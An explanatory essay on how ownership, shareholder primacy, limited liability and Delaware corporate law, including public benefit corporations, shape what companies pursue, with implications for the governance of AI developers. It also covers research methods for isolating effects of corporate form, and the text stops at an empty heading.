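# How ownership, shareholder primacy and limited liability shape what companies pursue, and what this implies for AI developers

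## What could make a company pursue one aim rather than another?

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people who own and run it, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Most large businesses in market economies are companies. Economists and lawyers have argued for about a century over how much a company's conduct depends on who owns it, who controls it, whose interests its managers must serve and who pays when it does harm.

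OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have each raised billions of dollars from profit-seeking investors while letting other people override those investors for the sake of a public mission (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). To judge whether this arrangement can work, we need to know something about how companies behave in general.

### The parts of a company

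*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that nearly all business corporations share across countries: a separate legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

A company's investors are its shareholders. Each share normally carries a cash-flow right, which is a claim to part of the profits, and a control right, which is a vote on board members and major transactions. In the standard company, both rights grow with the money invested, so someone who holds a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the profits and votes. Founders can separate these rights, for instance with dual-class shares, which give some holders a much larger share of the votes than of the profits. Ownership structure means who holds the shares and how profits and votes are divided among them. Corporate form means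 the legal type of the organisation: an ordinary corporation, a nonprofit (where nobody may both control the organisation and take its profits), or a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the people the firm affects and a stated public purpose).

Shareholders rarely run companies themselves. Many large American companies register in the US state of Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* puts the board of directors in charge of the business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board hires managers, called officers, to do the daily work.

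Dismissal follows the same chain. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) quotes a provision that generally lets holders of a majority of the votes remove a director with or without cause. Staggered boards, where only some seats come up for election each year, are an exception. Directors cannot remove one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. They can remove the chief executive, but shareholders usually cannot. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers directly, according to *Gorman v. Salamone* by the law firm Hodgson Russ. A majority of shareholders who want to remove a chief executive must therefore usually replace the board first.

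Creditors are the people the company owes money to under a contract. They have no vote, but they can write restrictions into a loan and go to a bankruptcy court if the company fails to pay. Employees, suppliers and customers also have contracts, which they can refuse to renew.

That leaves people with no contract, such as those who live downstream of a factory. Damage to them is outside harm, which economists call a negative externality. They cannot dismiss anyone or renegotiate terms, so they depend on courts and regulators. Limited liability weakens their position further, because shareholders, including parent companies, can lose what they invested but do not owe the firm's debts. This rule helps investors spread their money over many companies without watching each one closely, which makes capital cheaper. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more or lending less, but people injured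 by the company had no such chance, and Armour and colleagues doubt that limiting liability towards them is socially valuable.

### A firm has no single mind

In *Theory of the Firm*, one of the founding papers of the economics of corporate governance, Jensen and Meckling (1976) warned against the natural habit of talking about what a company wants: "The firm is not an individual." They described the firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among many people with conflicting aims, and compared its behaviour to that of a market, which people don't think of as having intentions.

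An observer infers a company's objective from its choices. Suppose a manufacturer installs filters only at the plants that inspectors visit. The observer may conclude that the company gives little weight to pollution, whatever it promises in its mission statement. This can be true even if nobody decided on such a policy, since it might have resulted from a bonus scheme, a tight budget and a plant manager's guess about what headquarters would approve.

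The best-known conflict inside the firm is between shareholders and managers. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means documented it in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which listed the largest shareholders of big American companies and found that top managers often held trivial stakes. This is the separation of ownership from control, in which some people bear the gains and losses while others make the decisions. However, *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) points out that outside the United States, controlling shareholders dominate large firms in most countries with stock markets. For the United States, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) surveyed the historical challenges and concluded that the separation remains an appropriate reference point.

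Jensen and Meckling call the resulting losses "agency costs", which they define as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on guaranteeing their good behaviour, and the "residual loss" that remains because managers still make some decisions the owners would not want. Ma and Shleifer sort the underlying misbehaviour into slack effort, perks, excessive growth and self-dealing, which call for different remedies. A modest shareholding can discourage a manager from wasting a dollar on needless expansion, because the manager may get only a few cents' worth of prestige from it. But a manager who diverts a dollar into a private account gains the whole dollar, which is why Berle and Means looked to the law.

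Agency costs, though, are losses to shareholders and don't include harm to outsiders. A manager who dumps waste in a river because it raises profits, and gets away with it, is a faithful agent. Jensen and Meckling list charitable donations alongside office furnishings as perks, since in both cases someone else is spending the shareholders' money. Shareholder primacy, the norm that managers should run a company mainly in the financial interest of its shareholders, is one response to agency costs. It may benefit savers a good deal without helping outsiders the company harms, such as people living downstream.

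### A simple model of the weight on outside harm

A small model helps to keep these things apart. It is an explanatory device and does not describe how any real board deliberates. Suppose the people who decide for a company choose a level of care, c, to maximise

profit(c) − s · H(c)

Here H(c) is the expected outside harm in dollars, meaning its probability times its size, and s is the weight the decision-makers put on it. At s = 0 they ignore harm to strangers. At s = 1 they treat a dollar of it exactly like a lost dollar of profit. Take a chemical company with three options, in millions of dollars:

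| Level of care | Profit | Expected outside harm | Score at s = 0 | Score at s = 0.5 | Score at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 80 | **100** | 60 | 20 |
| Medium | 90 | 40 | 90 | **70** | 50 |
| High | 70 | 10 | 70 | 65 | **60** |

The best choice moves from low to medium care once s passes 0.25, because that step costs 10 in profit and avoids 40 in harm. It moves to high care at about 0.67, because the next step costs 20 and avoids 30. A reform could therefore double s from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing the company's emissions, while a much smaller increase that crossed one of these thresholds would change them a lot. So a study that finds no change in conduct doesn't show that priorities stayed the same.

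The model draws on Hart and Zingales's *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), which gives the example of a clean technology that earns $100 and does no damage, and a dirty one that earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The clean one is better for society by $10, but a decision-maker will choose it only if the weight they put on the damage, s, is above 5/6. If the cleaner option also earned more, they would choose it at any weight, so we can't infer s from good conduct that is also the most profitable option.

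### How structure could move the weight

Legal liability is one way to change what a company pursues. If courts make a company pay for half the harm it causes, even perfectly selfish managers will act as though s were 0.5. The threat weakens if victims cannot prove their case, or if the company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court could award.

A company's aims can also depend on the preferences of whoever controls it. Hart and Zingales observe that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken and might also vote for a cleaner company. Ma and Shleifer are sceptical. They argue that if shareholders cared about such goals, they would pay more for shares in companies that pursue them, which would raise those companies' market value. They also read research on shareholder activism as suggesting that most shareholders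 mainly want value. Hart and Zingales answer that people feel responsible only for outcomes they help decide, so the same person may pay full price for tobacco shares and still vote against a tobacco venture. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they note that some shareholders do push companies towards actions that may reduce market value. How common this is remains an empirical question, and it probably varies a lot between founders, index funds and hedge funds.

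Managers' pay and job security are the remaining route. Ma and Shleifer report that share-based pay at large American companies went from almost nothing in the early twentieth century to most of top executives' compensation by the twenty-first. This rewards managers for profit, and harm to outsiders reduces their pay only to the extent that the company will have to pay for it. Fear of dismissal also pushes managers towards profit if the people who can dismiss them care mostly about money. Hart and Zingales think many boards also overestimate how far the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Protecting managers from dismissal reduces this pressure, but it doesn't by itself raise s. It gives managers more freedom to pursue whatever they care about, which could be the river or a corporate jet.

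### How long a high weight can last

Suppose a founder with a high s runs the company carefully and then sells it to the public. Hart and Zingales show how a takeover could undo her choice. In their example, the clean company is worth $100. A bidder offers $120 and says that anyone who holds out will get less, say $110, if he wins. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so even those who prefer a clean company sell. The bidder switches to the dirty technology, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30. Nobody profits from doing the reverse, because a buyer who pays $150 for the dirty company and cleans it up is left with one worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They concede that this effect is weaker than it used to be, because Delaware courts have restricted such two-price offers and takeover defences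 now effectively force a bidder to win a vote.

The need to raise capital also works against caution, though less visibly. In the chemical example, ignoring interest, founders who must raise $35 million could sell 35 per cent of a low-care company that will earn $100 million. A high-care company will earn $70 million, so they would have to sell half of it. If the shares carry votes, the more cautious founders lose their majority, and with it the control that let them be cautious. This pressure is weaker for a company that can finance itself from its own profits, or whose owners accept lower returns.

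Tougher competition can reduce the profit that owners give up by avoiding harm. Hart and Zingales consider a firm too small to influence the market price. Suppose it can sell 10 million units, each costing $6 to make by a dirty method or $8 by a clean one, and the dirty method does $25 million of damage in total. At a price of $10, switching to the clean method sacrifices $20 million of profit, so owners will choose it only if they give a dollar of damage more than 0.8 times the weight of a dollar of profit. At a price of $7, the clean method loses money, so the alternative to dirty production is to close. Closing sacrifices only $10 million, so a weight above 0.4 is enough. But managers and workers will resist closing the factory, and the firms that stay in business are the dirty ones. The choice is harder in a market with only two rivals, because a firm that avoids the damage may lose its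 customers to a competitor that does more damage than it would have done.

### The case that structure adds little

One could accept all of this and still think that ownership and control matter little, because regulation can constrain companies directly. If the government bans the low-care option, it no longer matters whether s is zero or 0.2. The economist Milton Friedman held that companies should make money within the rules and leave harm to outsiders for governments and individuals to address. Writing about companies' use of AI, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses that external regulation remains important. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard governance expert's view that internal arrangements cannot handle potentially catastrophic risks and that public rules are inevitable. Hart and Zingales reply that politics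 often fails, and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. Their reply supports paying attention to company structure where rules are weak, but it doesn't show that structure matters everywhere.

The bargaining power of employees and suppliers is a further reason for doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that AI developers guarded against shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold equity and also provide talent or computing power that the company cannot do without. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the formal right to do so and no shareholders above it, but Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

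The people in charge may also matter more than the legal form they choose. A founder who already cares about outside harm is more likely to set up a public benefit corporation, so the company's good conduct may result from her values rather than its structure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses respond better to environmental problems than shareholder-owned firms, and proposes converting the core AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits. Selection could also explain that difference, because people who found cooperatives are not a random sample of business founders.

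Still, a company's structure has sometimes clearly changed a decision. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever then faced boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' control rights changed what the company did for about a year, but the lasting result was the opposite of what they had wanted. Fried and Reiter conclude from this that such directors can do too much as well as too little.

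## Does the law require companies to maximise profit?

The law does not require companies to maximise profit in most decisions. Delaware's corporate statute does not mandate it, and judges rarely ask whether a wage, a price or a safety measure earned as much as it could have. Directors do have fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Courts enforce these duties loosely in daily business and much more strictly when directors sell the company.

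### Henry Ford's dividends

In the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million over the next year. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, wanted to roughly double the factory, build an iron smelter and sell cars for $360 when he could have sold them for $440. At the lower price, the company gave up at least $48 million. He also planned to pay no special dividends for the time being. He said his ambition was to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

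In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It said directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not replace it. The court upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. But it lifted a lower court's ban on the company's planned expansion, remarking that "judges are not business experts", and did not make the company raise its prices. The dividend was a fairly easy decision, because the company could have paid for all its planned building at once and still had nearly $30 million left.

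The line about profit became famous, although, as ProMarket points out, a Michigan ruling does not bind other states. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, calls it "mythmaking" to cite the case as proof that shareholder primacy has always guided corporate law. A historical article titled *Dodge v. Ford* argues that Ford needed cash for the huge River Rouge plant, and that his high wages kept union organisers away and protected a very profitable monopoly. Admitting this in court would have hurt the brand. If that is right, Ford had business reasons for his decisions, and the judges took his philanthropic explanation at face value.

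### Why judges leave most decisions alone

Lawyers call this kind of restraint the business judgment rule. As the Delaware Court of Chancery described it in a 2010 case, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Judges won't interfere if any rational business purpose could explain the decision. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome. The directors must then prove that the deal was entirely fair.

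Suppose the board of the chemical company from the previous section chooses medium care, giving up $10 million of profit to avoid $40 million of outside harm. If a shareholder sues, the board can answer that cleaner plants mean fewer lawsuits and friendlier regulators. A judge has no good way to check this. Judges who punished honest guesses that turned out badly would also make directors more timid than most shareholders want.

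Judges sometimes supply the business reason themselves. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the club was losing money because its president refused to install lights for night games. The president allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, suggesting that a worse neighbourhood might keep spectators away.

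The rule also protects a board that does little to prevent harm to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should avoid profits that come at the expense of the wider economy, because most investors hold diversified portfolios. The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. Boards therefore have no general duty to shareholders to reduce outside harm, though CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that they remain free to do so. However, directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if the fines would cost less than compliance.

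### Why a sale is different

In autumn 1985, the cosmetics company Revlon was fighting a takeover by Pantry Pride. Revlon had earlier given some shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for their shares. The notes lost about an eighth of their value when the board agreed to waive terms that protected them, and noteholders threatened to sue. The board then accepted $57.25 a share from a friendlier bidder, Forstmann Little, which also promised to support the notes. In return, Revlon agreed not to seek other buyers. If a rival took 40 per cent of the shares, Forstmann would also have the option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $58.

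In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court blocked these arrangements. It held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers" who had to get shareholders the best price. Directors could look after other groups before that point if shareholders also stood to benefit in some way, but not during an auction.

Directors can usually defend spending on staff by saying that shareholders will gain later from a loyal workforce. That defence fails when shareholders are selling for cash, because they will never get back a dollar that goes to noteholders or staff. A court can also compare two bids far more easily than two long-term strategies. And directors facing a takeover often have personal reasons to favour one group over another, as Revlon's did when they worried that the noteholders would sue them.

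The duty applies only when a board sells the company or gives up control in some other way. It then requires the board to take reasonable steps to get the best available price, according to Faegre Drinker (2022). A board can usually decline to sell at all.

Founders can also lose the courts' deference by being candid about their motives. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads. eBay owned a minority stake and had started a competing site. In 2008 the two men adopted a poison pill, which dilutes anyone who buys more than a set share of the company. This stopped eBay from selling its stake in one block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

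In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled craigslist's poison pill. The judge admired the founders' wish to serve communities, but held that people who form a for-profit corporation and take an outside investor's money must act to promote its value for shareholders. They could not use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected this aim. He also based the ruling on findings that the founders had wanted to punish eBay and that the pill did not serve its stated purpose. The ruling did not require craigslist to charge for its advertisements. The founders still had most of the votes and could preserve its culture for as long as they kept that majority.

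Minority shareholders have since lost some legal protection. In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which protects certain deals with controlling shareholders from legal challenge. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), a deal can qualify if an informed committee of disinterested directors, the disinterested minority shareholders, or both approve it. The law also limits shareholders' access to company records, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. Directors still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but a small shareholder will find it harder to enforce them against a controlling shareholder.

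### The sale of Twitter

In April 2022, Twitter's directors agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk for $54.20 a share, about 38 per cent above the earlier market price. Technology shares then fell and Musk tried to back out. Twitter sued him in Delaware, and on the eve of the trial he agreed to pay in full. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, found that shareholders other than Musk gained about $10.3 billion from the deal and four top executives gained about $215 million.

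The agreement gave employees no extra severance pay. It promised that those who stayed would keep the same salaries for a year, but they had no right to enforce the promise. Within about a week of taking over, Musk dismissed roughly half of the 7,500 staff, and four months later about 1,800 remained. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people dismissed first would have cost $185 million, or 1.8 per cent of the other shareholders' gain.

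Bebchuk and colleagues think *Revlon* did not forbid such a payment. Until the board signed, it could have refused to sell unless Musk accepted some protection for staff. No rival bidder was waiting, and shareholders approved the deal by 98.6 per cent, so they would almost certainly have approved a slightly lower price. Hinks (2023), in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale 'overstated'*, reports other experts who blame the law and argue that employees will come second as long as it puts shareholders first. A commentary on JD Supra called the outcome unsurprising for a similar reason.

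The critics have a point about severance, which would probably have reduced what shareholders received. Their explanation is less convincing for requests that would have cost nothing. *Revlon* doesn't stop a board from asking a buyer for a non-binding pledge about layoffs or for information about its plans, but Twitter's leaders apparently didn't ask Musk for either.

### Permission to consider others

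More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes. These generally allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities, including during a takeover. Most permit this without requiring it, and the groups they list get no right to sue. Bebchuk and colleagues report that leaders of over 100 companies sold under such statutes generally disregarded those groups when negotiating the sale.

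British law turns some of this permission into a duty. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe in good faith will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (shareholders). They must consider employees, suppliers, the community, the environment and the long term as they do so, but shareholders' benefit remains the goal. Directors owe this duty to the company, so someone living near a company's factory cannot sue them for breaking it.

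### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Delaware went further in 2013, when it created the public benefit corporation (PBC). Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad effect, on people other than shareholders. For example, a chemical company could name cleaner rivers. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit in the charter. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary Delaware company, whose directors may weigh other people's interests only as far as doing so helps shareholders financially.

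The statute doesn't set weights for the interests a board must balance. One board might count a dollar of outside harm as ten cents and another as a full dollar, and both could claim to be balancing. A director meets the duty by studying the relevant information, having no conflict of interest and reaching a decision that some sensible person could support. Even a director who fails this test will usually pay nothing. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, and under section 365(c) a failure to balance counts as neither of those unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

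Outsiders cannot enforce the balance. People downstream of a PBC's factory can still sue the company for pollution under ordinary law, but under section 365(b) its directors owe them no duty. There is a reasonable case for this, since almost anyone might claim that a large company affects them, and their demands would conflict. Enforcement therefore depends on shareholders, who can sue under section 367 only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

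For a listed company worth $10 billion, the threshold is therefore 0.02 per cent. An environmental group with $2 million to invest could buy the right to challenge later decisions. For an unlisted company worth $100 billion, challengers would need shares worth $2 billion. Most investors with that much money in a company probably bought in for the returns, so they are unlikely to sue the company for making too much profit.

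People who don't own shares may not learn how the directors balanced the competing interests. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Since 2020, a company has also been able to give up PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting shares approves, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

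A Delaware court first tested the balancing duty in the sale of a company in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Two large lenders had gained control of MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans, through a financing deal. The plaintiffs accused the committee that evaluated the deal of breaching its duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026). The court dismissed the claim under section 365(b). It also held that PBC directors have no duty to maximise the sale price, because such a duty would contradict the balancing requirement. According to Wilson Sonsini, the judge left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other decisions.

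The ruling removes a serious obstacle for a PBC board that wants to sell to a more careful buyer at a lower price. It protected the directors from investors but gave people outside the company no new way to hold them to the mission. The 2026 amendments to Delaware's corporate statute do not change the PBC rules, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

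### Whom should directors serve?

In a 1970 magazine essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, Friedman treated an executive as the shareholders' employee. He argued that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, and by more than is good for the company, is spending other people's money. In his view, the executive is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, though no voter chose him to do so. Shareholders who want less pollution can instead spend their own dividends on reducing it.

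Hart and Zingales agree that managers work for shareholders, but think that Friedman's last step often fails. In their example from the previous section, the dirty technology earned an extra $50 and did $60 of damage. If shareholders could repair the damage for $20, they should take the money and repair it, but if the repair would cost $200, they would do better to stop the company from causing the damage. Hart and Zingales suspect that Walmart's sales of high-capacity gun magazines resemble the second case, because not selling them is probably cheaper than undoing the harm later. They propose that managers serve shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and that shareholders vote on company policy. The people downstream would still depend on whether shareholders care about them.

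The law professor Lynn Stout rejected shareholder value both as a reading of the law and as a goal. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she argued that the business judgment rule gives boards wide discretion and that *Revlon* covers few decisions. She also doubted that shareholders have a single interest for directors to maximise, since someone saving for retirement in thirty years and a hedge fund that will sell next month may want different things from the same company. Stout preferred boards that could weigh these interests against those of employees, customers and the public.

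Strine thinks this makes the law sound better than it is. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), which he wrote as Delaware's chief justice, he pointed out that only shareholders can elect directors, vote on mergers and sue to enforce directors' duties. Directors will therefore mostly serve shareholders. He worried that telling workers otherwise would distract from protections that might help them, such as stronger regulation.

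Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that nothing changes if directors help other groups only when it is profitable, and that directors with discretion to go further have little reason to use it. In 2019 the chief executives of more than 180 large American companies had signed a pledge to serve all their stakeholders. When Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign, only one of the 48 that replied said its board had.

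Stout seems right that courts seldom force a company to pursue profit, although the *eBay* ruling counts against her view. Strine, Bebchuk and Tallarita better explain why boards tend to pursue it anyway. But their argument is about directors whom shareholders elect and reward, so it applies much less to directors elected by others, an arrangement some AI developers have set up.

### Where the pressure comes from

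In daily business, the law lets an ordinary board be quite generous to outsiders, as long as it can point to some eventual benefit for shareholders. Directors must obey the law, avoid self-dealing and seek a good price once they decide to sell the company. Within those limits, a board can be within its rights whether it ignores harm to outsiders or spends heavily to prevent it.

So directors often have stronger reasons than fear of a court to put profit first. Shareholders can vote them out. Executives' pay also gives them a personal stake. At Twitter, about $141 million of the four executives' $215 million came from severance and share awards that the takeover paid out. A company that needs new capital must also offer investors a return they will accept, whatever goals its charter sets.

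Changing directors' legal duty without removing these pressures may achieve little. A PBC whose directors depend on profit-seeking shareholders can strongly favour profit without breaching section 365. Craigslist was an ordinary corporation, but even after losing in court, its founders could keep most advertisements free because they held a majority of the votes.

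## Why is it hard to show that corporate form changes behaviour?

Other founders with the same majority of the votes might have run craigslist differently from Newmark and Buckmaster. A researcher might find that founder-controlled websites charge lower prices than others, but still not know how much of the difference came from voting control and how much from the founders themselves.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random, but nobody assigns company structures that way. The better studies therefore rely on events, such as a new law, that changed who had power over some companies for reasons unrelated to how those companies behaved. Such events are rare, and the best-known ones turned out to be much messier than researchers had assumed.

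### Owners choose their structures

Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, studied 511 large American companies. The five largest shareholders held about 1 per cent of the shares in one company and 87 per cent in another. Demsetz and Lehn argued that owners had good reasons for these differences. Big companies have more scattered owners because a given percentage of a big company costs more. Companies with unstable profits have more concentrated owners because someone has to watch closely to tell whether poor results are the manager's fault. Ownership is more scattered at banks and utilities, where regulators do some of the watching. These factors, plus whether the company was in the media business, explained about a third of the variation in ownership concentration.

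If owners choose the structure that suits their company, no structure has to be more profitable overall than the others. A family that sells shares to the public loses some control over managers but gets cheaper capital. Demsetz and Lehn found no significant relationship between concentrated ownership and profit rates, and they took this as evidence against Berle and Means's worries about scattered shareholders. But their result doesn't show that ownership is unimportant. People who wear glasses may see about as well as people who don't need them, but they would see badly without them. Similarly, a company might earn less under a structure that didn't suit it.

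Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but their data don't record some of the reasons a company has a particular structure. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the determinants of managerial ownership*, argued that managers' shareholdings and their company's performance both depend on features of the company that outsiders can only partly observe. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001), trying to explain why research on ownership and performance had produced such conflicting results, wrote that some well-known studies ignored this problem.

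The values of founders and investors are especially hard to observe. In 1984 Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, tried to issue shares with ten votes each. The Bancroft family already owned 56 per cent of the company, and the company's chairman said the purpose was to preserve a "quasi public trust philosophy" and the paper's independence. If a researcher later found that the *Journal* was more independent than its rivals, the shares might have helped, but the family cared about independence before it had them, and investors who disliked the arrangement could buy shares in something else. This kind of selection affects almost every comparison between corporate forms.

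### Other explanations for the same difference

A company's conduct can also shape its structure. A board that expects two bad years may adopt a poison pill because it fears that a low share price will attract bidders. If profits then fall as expected, the data will link pills to poor performance, even though the pill did no damage. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, raise a similar concern about buyouts. Investors prefer to buy companies whose prospects look good, so profits may rise after a buyout even if the new owners change nothing.

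Industry and size can mislead in the same way. In Demsetz and Lehn's data, the top five shareholders' combined stake was about 14 percentage points smaller in utilities, and about 13 points larger in media companies, than in otherwise similar companies. Because utilities burn coal and newspapers don't, someone who compared a power company with a family newspaper could wrongly conclude that scattered ownership causes pollution. Comparing companies within the same industry removes this error but leaves most differences in ownership unexplained, since Demsetz and Lehn found that few industries had a distinctive ownership pattern.

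The effect of corporate form is hard to isolate because several things often change at once. When Walt Disney died, his company lost both its dominant owner and its top manager. Its share price soon rose by 25 per cent, and investors had reportedly disliked his policy of keeping many Disney films off television. We can't tell from this case alone whether the problem was that one person had so much control or that this particular person disliked television. Buyouts are even harder to interpret, because they often bring new owners, new managers and a lot of new debt at the same time.

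*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) examined whether top managers' habits follow them from one company to another. It tracked about 500 managers who each worked for at least two of about 600 large companies between 1969 and 1999. The average company made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile for acquisitions was associated with 0.49 fewer than expected, and one at the 75th percentile with 0.44 more. When Bertrand and Schoar reran the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years early, the pattern almost vanished, which suggests that policies changed after the manager arrived. But they warned that companies don't hire top managers at random, so their results were not estimates of managers' causal effect.

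Later work makes even this pattern doubtful. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's situation. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but they changed a lot after departures connected to the company's situation. Boards may therefore often replace the chief executive because they already want a new strategy. *Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) randomly reassigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, and the fake careers produced results about as strong as the real ones. Managers may still matter a great deal, but this method probably can't measure how much.

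Failed companies also tend to drop out of the data. Suppose two founders each use their voting control to bet the company on a favourite project, and one company collapses while the other succeeds. A study of companies that exist today would include only the second, making founder control look more successful than it was. Demsetz and Lehn used sixty months of share prices from 1976 to 1980, so their sample would have excluded a company that collapsed in 1978.

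Finally, companies with different structures disclose different information. Demsetz and Lehn suspected that some owners of professional sports clubs would give up profit to win a championship. They knew from lawsuit records who owned 121 clubs, but could not check their suspicion because they had no systematic profit figures. Unequal disclosure can also create the appearance of a difference where none exists. If a listed chemical company tells investors about every spill and a private competitor reports only what its regulator demands, the listed company will look dirtier even if both have the same spills.

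### Three research designs

Difference-in-differences compares the change in companies that an event affected with the change in similar companies that it did not. Bertrand and Mullainathan give the example of two factories in New York. One belongs to a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed a law against hostile takeovers in 1988, and the other to a company incorporated in California, which did not. Corporate law follows the state where a company is incorporated, so only the first factory's owner gets the protection, although both factories face the same local economy. With invented wages, the calculation looks like this:

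| Factories in New York | Hourly wage before the law | Hourly wage after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner incorporated in Delaware | $10.00 | $10.50 | +$0.50 |
| Owner incorporated in California | $9.00 | $9.40 | +$0.40 |

Wages at the Delaware company's factory rose by 50 cents, but 40 cents of that would probably have come anyway, since wages at the factory next door rose by 40 cents. The estimated effect of the law is the remaining 10 cents, or 1 per cent of the original wage. The two factories can start from different wages, as long as their wages would have risen by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether wages in the two groups changed by similar amounts before the law.

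An instrumental variable is a nearly random factor that pushes some companies towards a structure and does not affect their conduct in any other way. Suppose families keep control of 60 per cent of companies when the founder's first child is a son and 40 per cent when it is a daughter, and that companies in the first group average 9 accidents a year and those in the second 10. If the child's sex affects accidents only through family control, then a 20-point difference in family control prevents an average of one accident a year per company, and family control itself prevents 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. This assumption is the method's weak point, because if having a daughter also makes founders more careful, the estimate is wrong, and dividing by 0.2 makes the error five times larger.

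Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If a shareholder proposal passes with 50 per cent of the vote, companies where it got 50.5 per cent probably resemble those where it got 49.5 per cent, except that the proposal passed. A jump in conduct at the cut-off is then good evidence of an effect. But managers who can count votes in advance may arrange to win the close ones. The result also applies only to companies with close votes, and might not hold where nearly all shareholders agree.

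### The antitakeover laws

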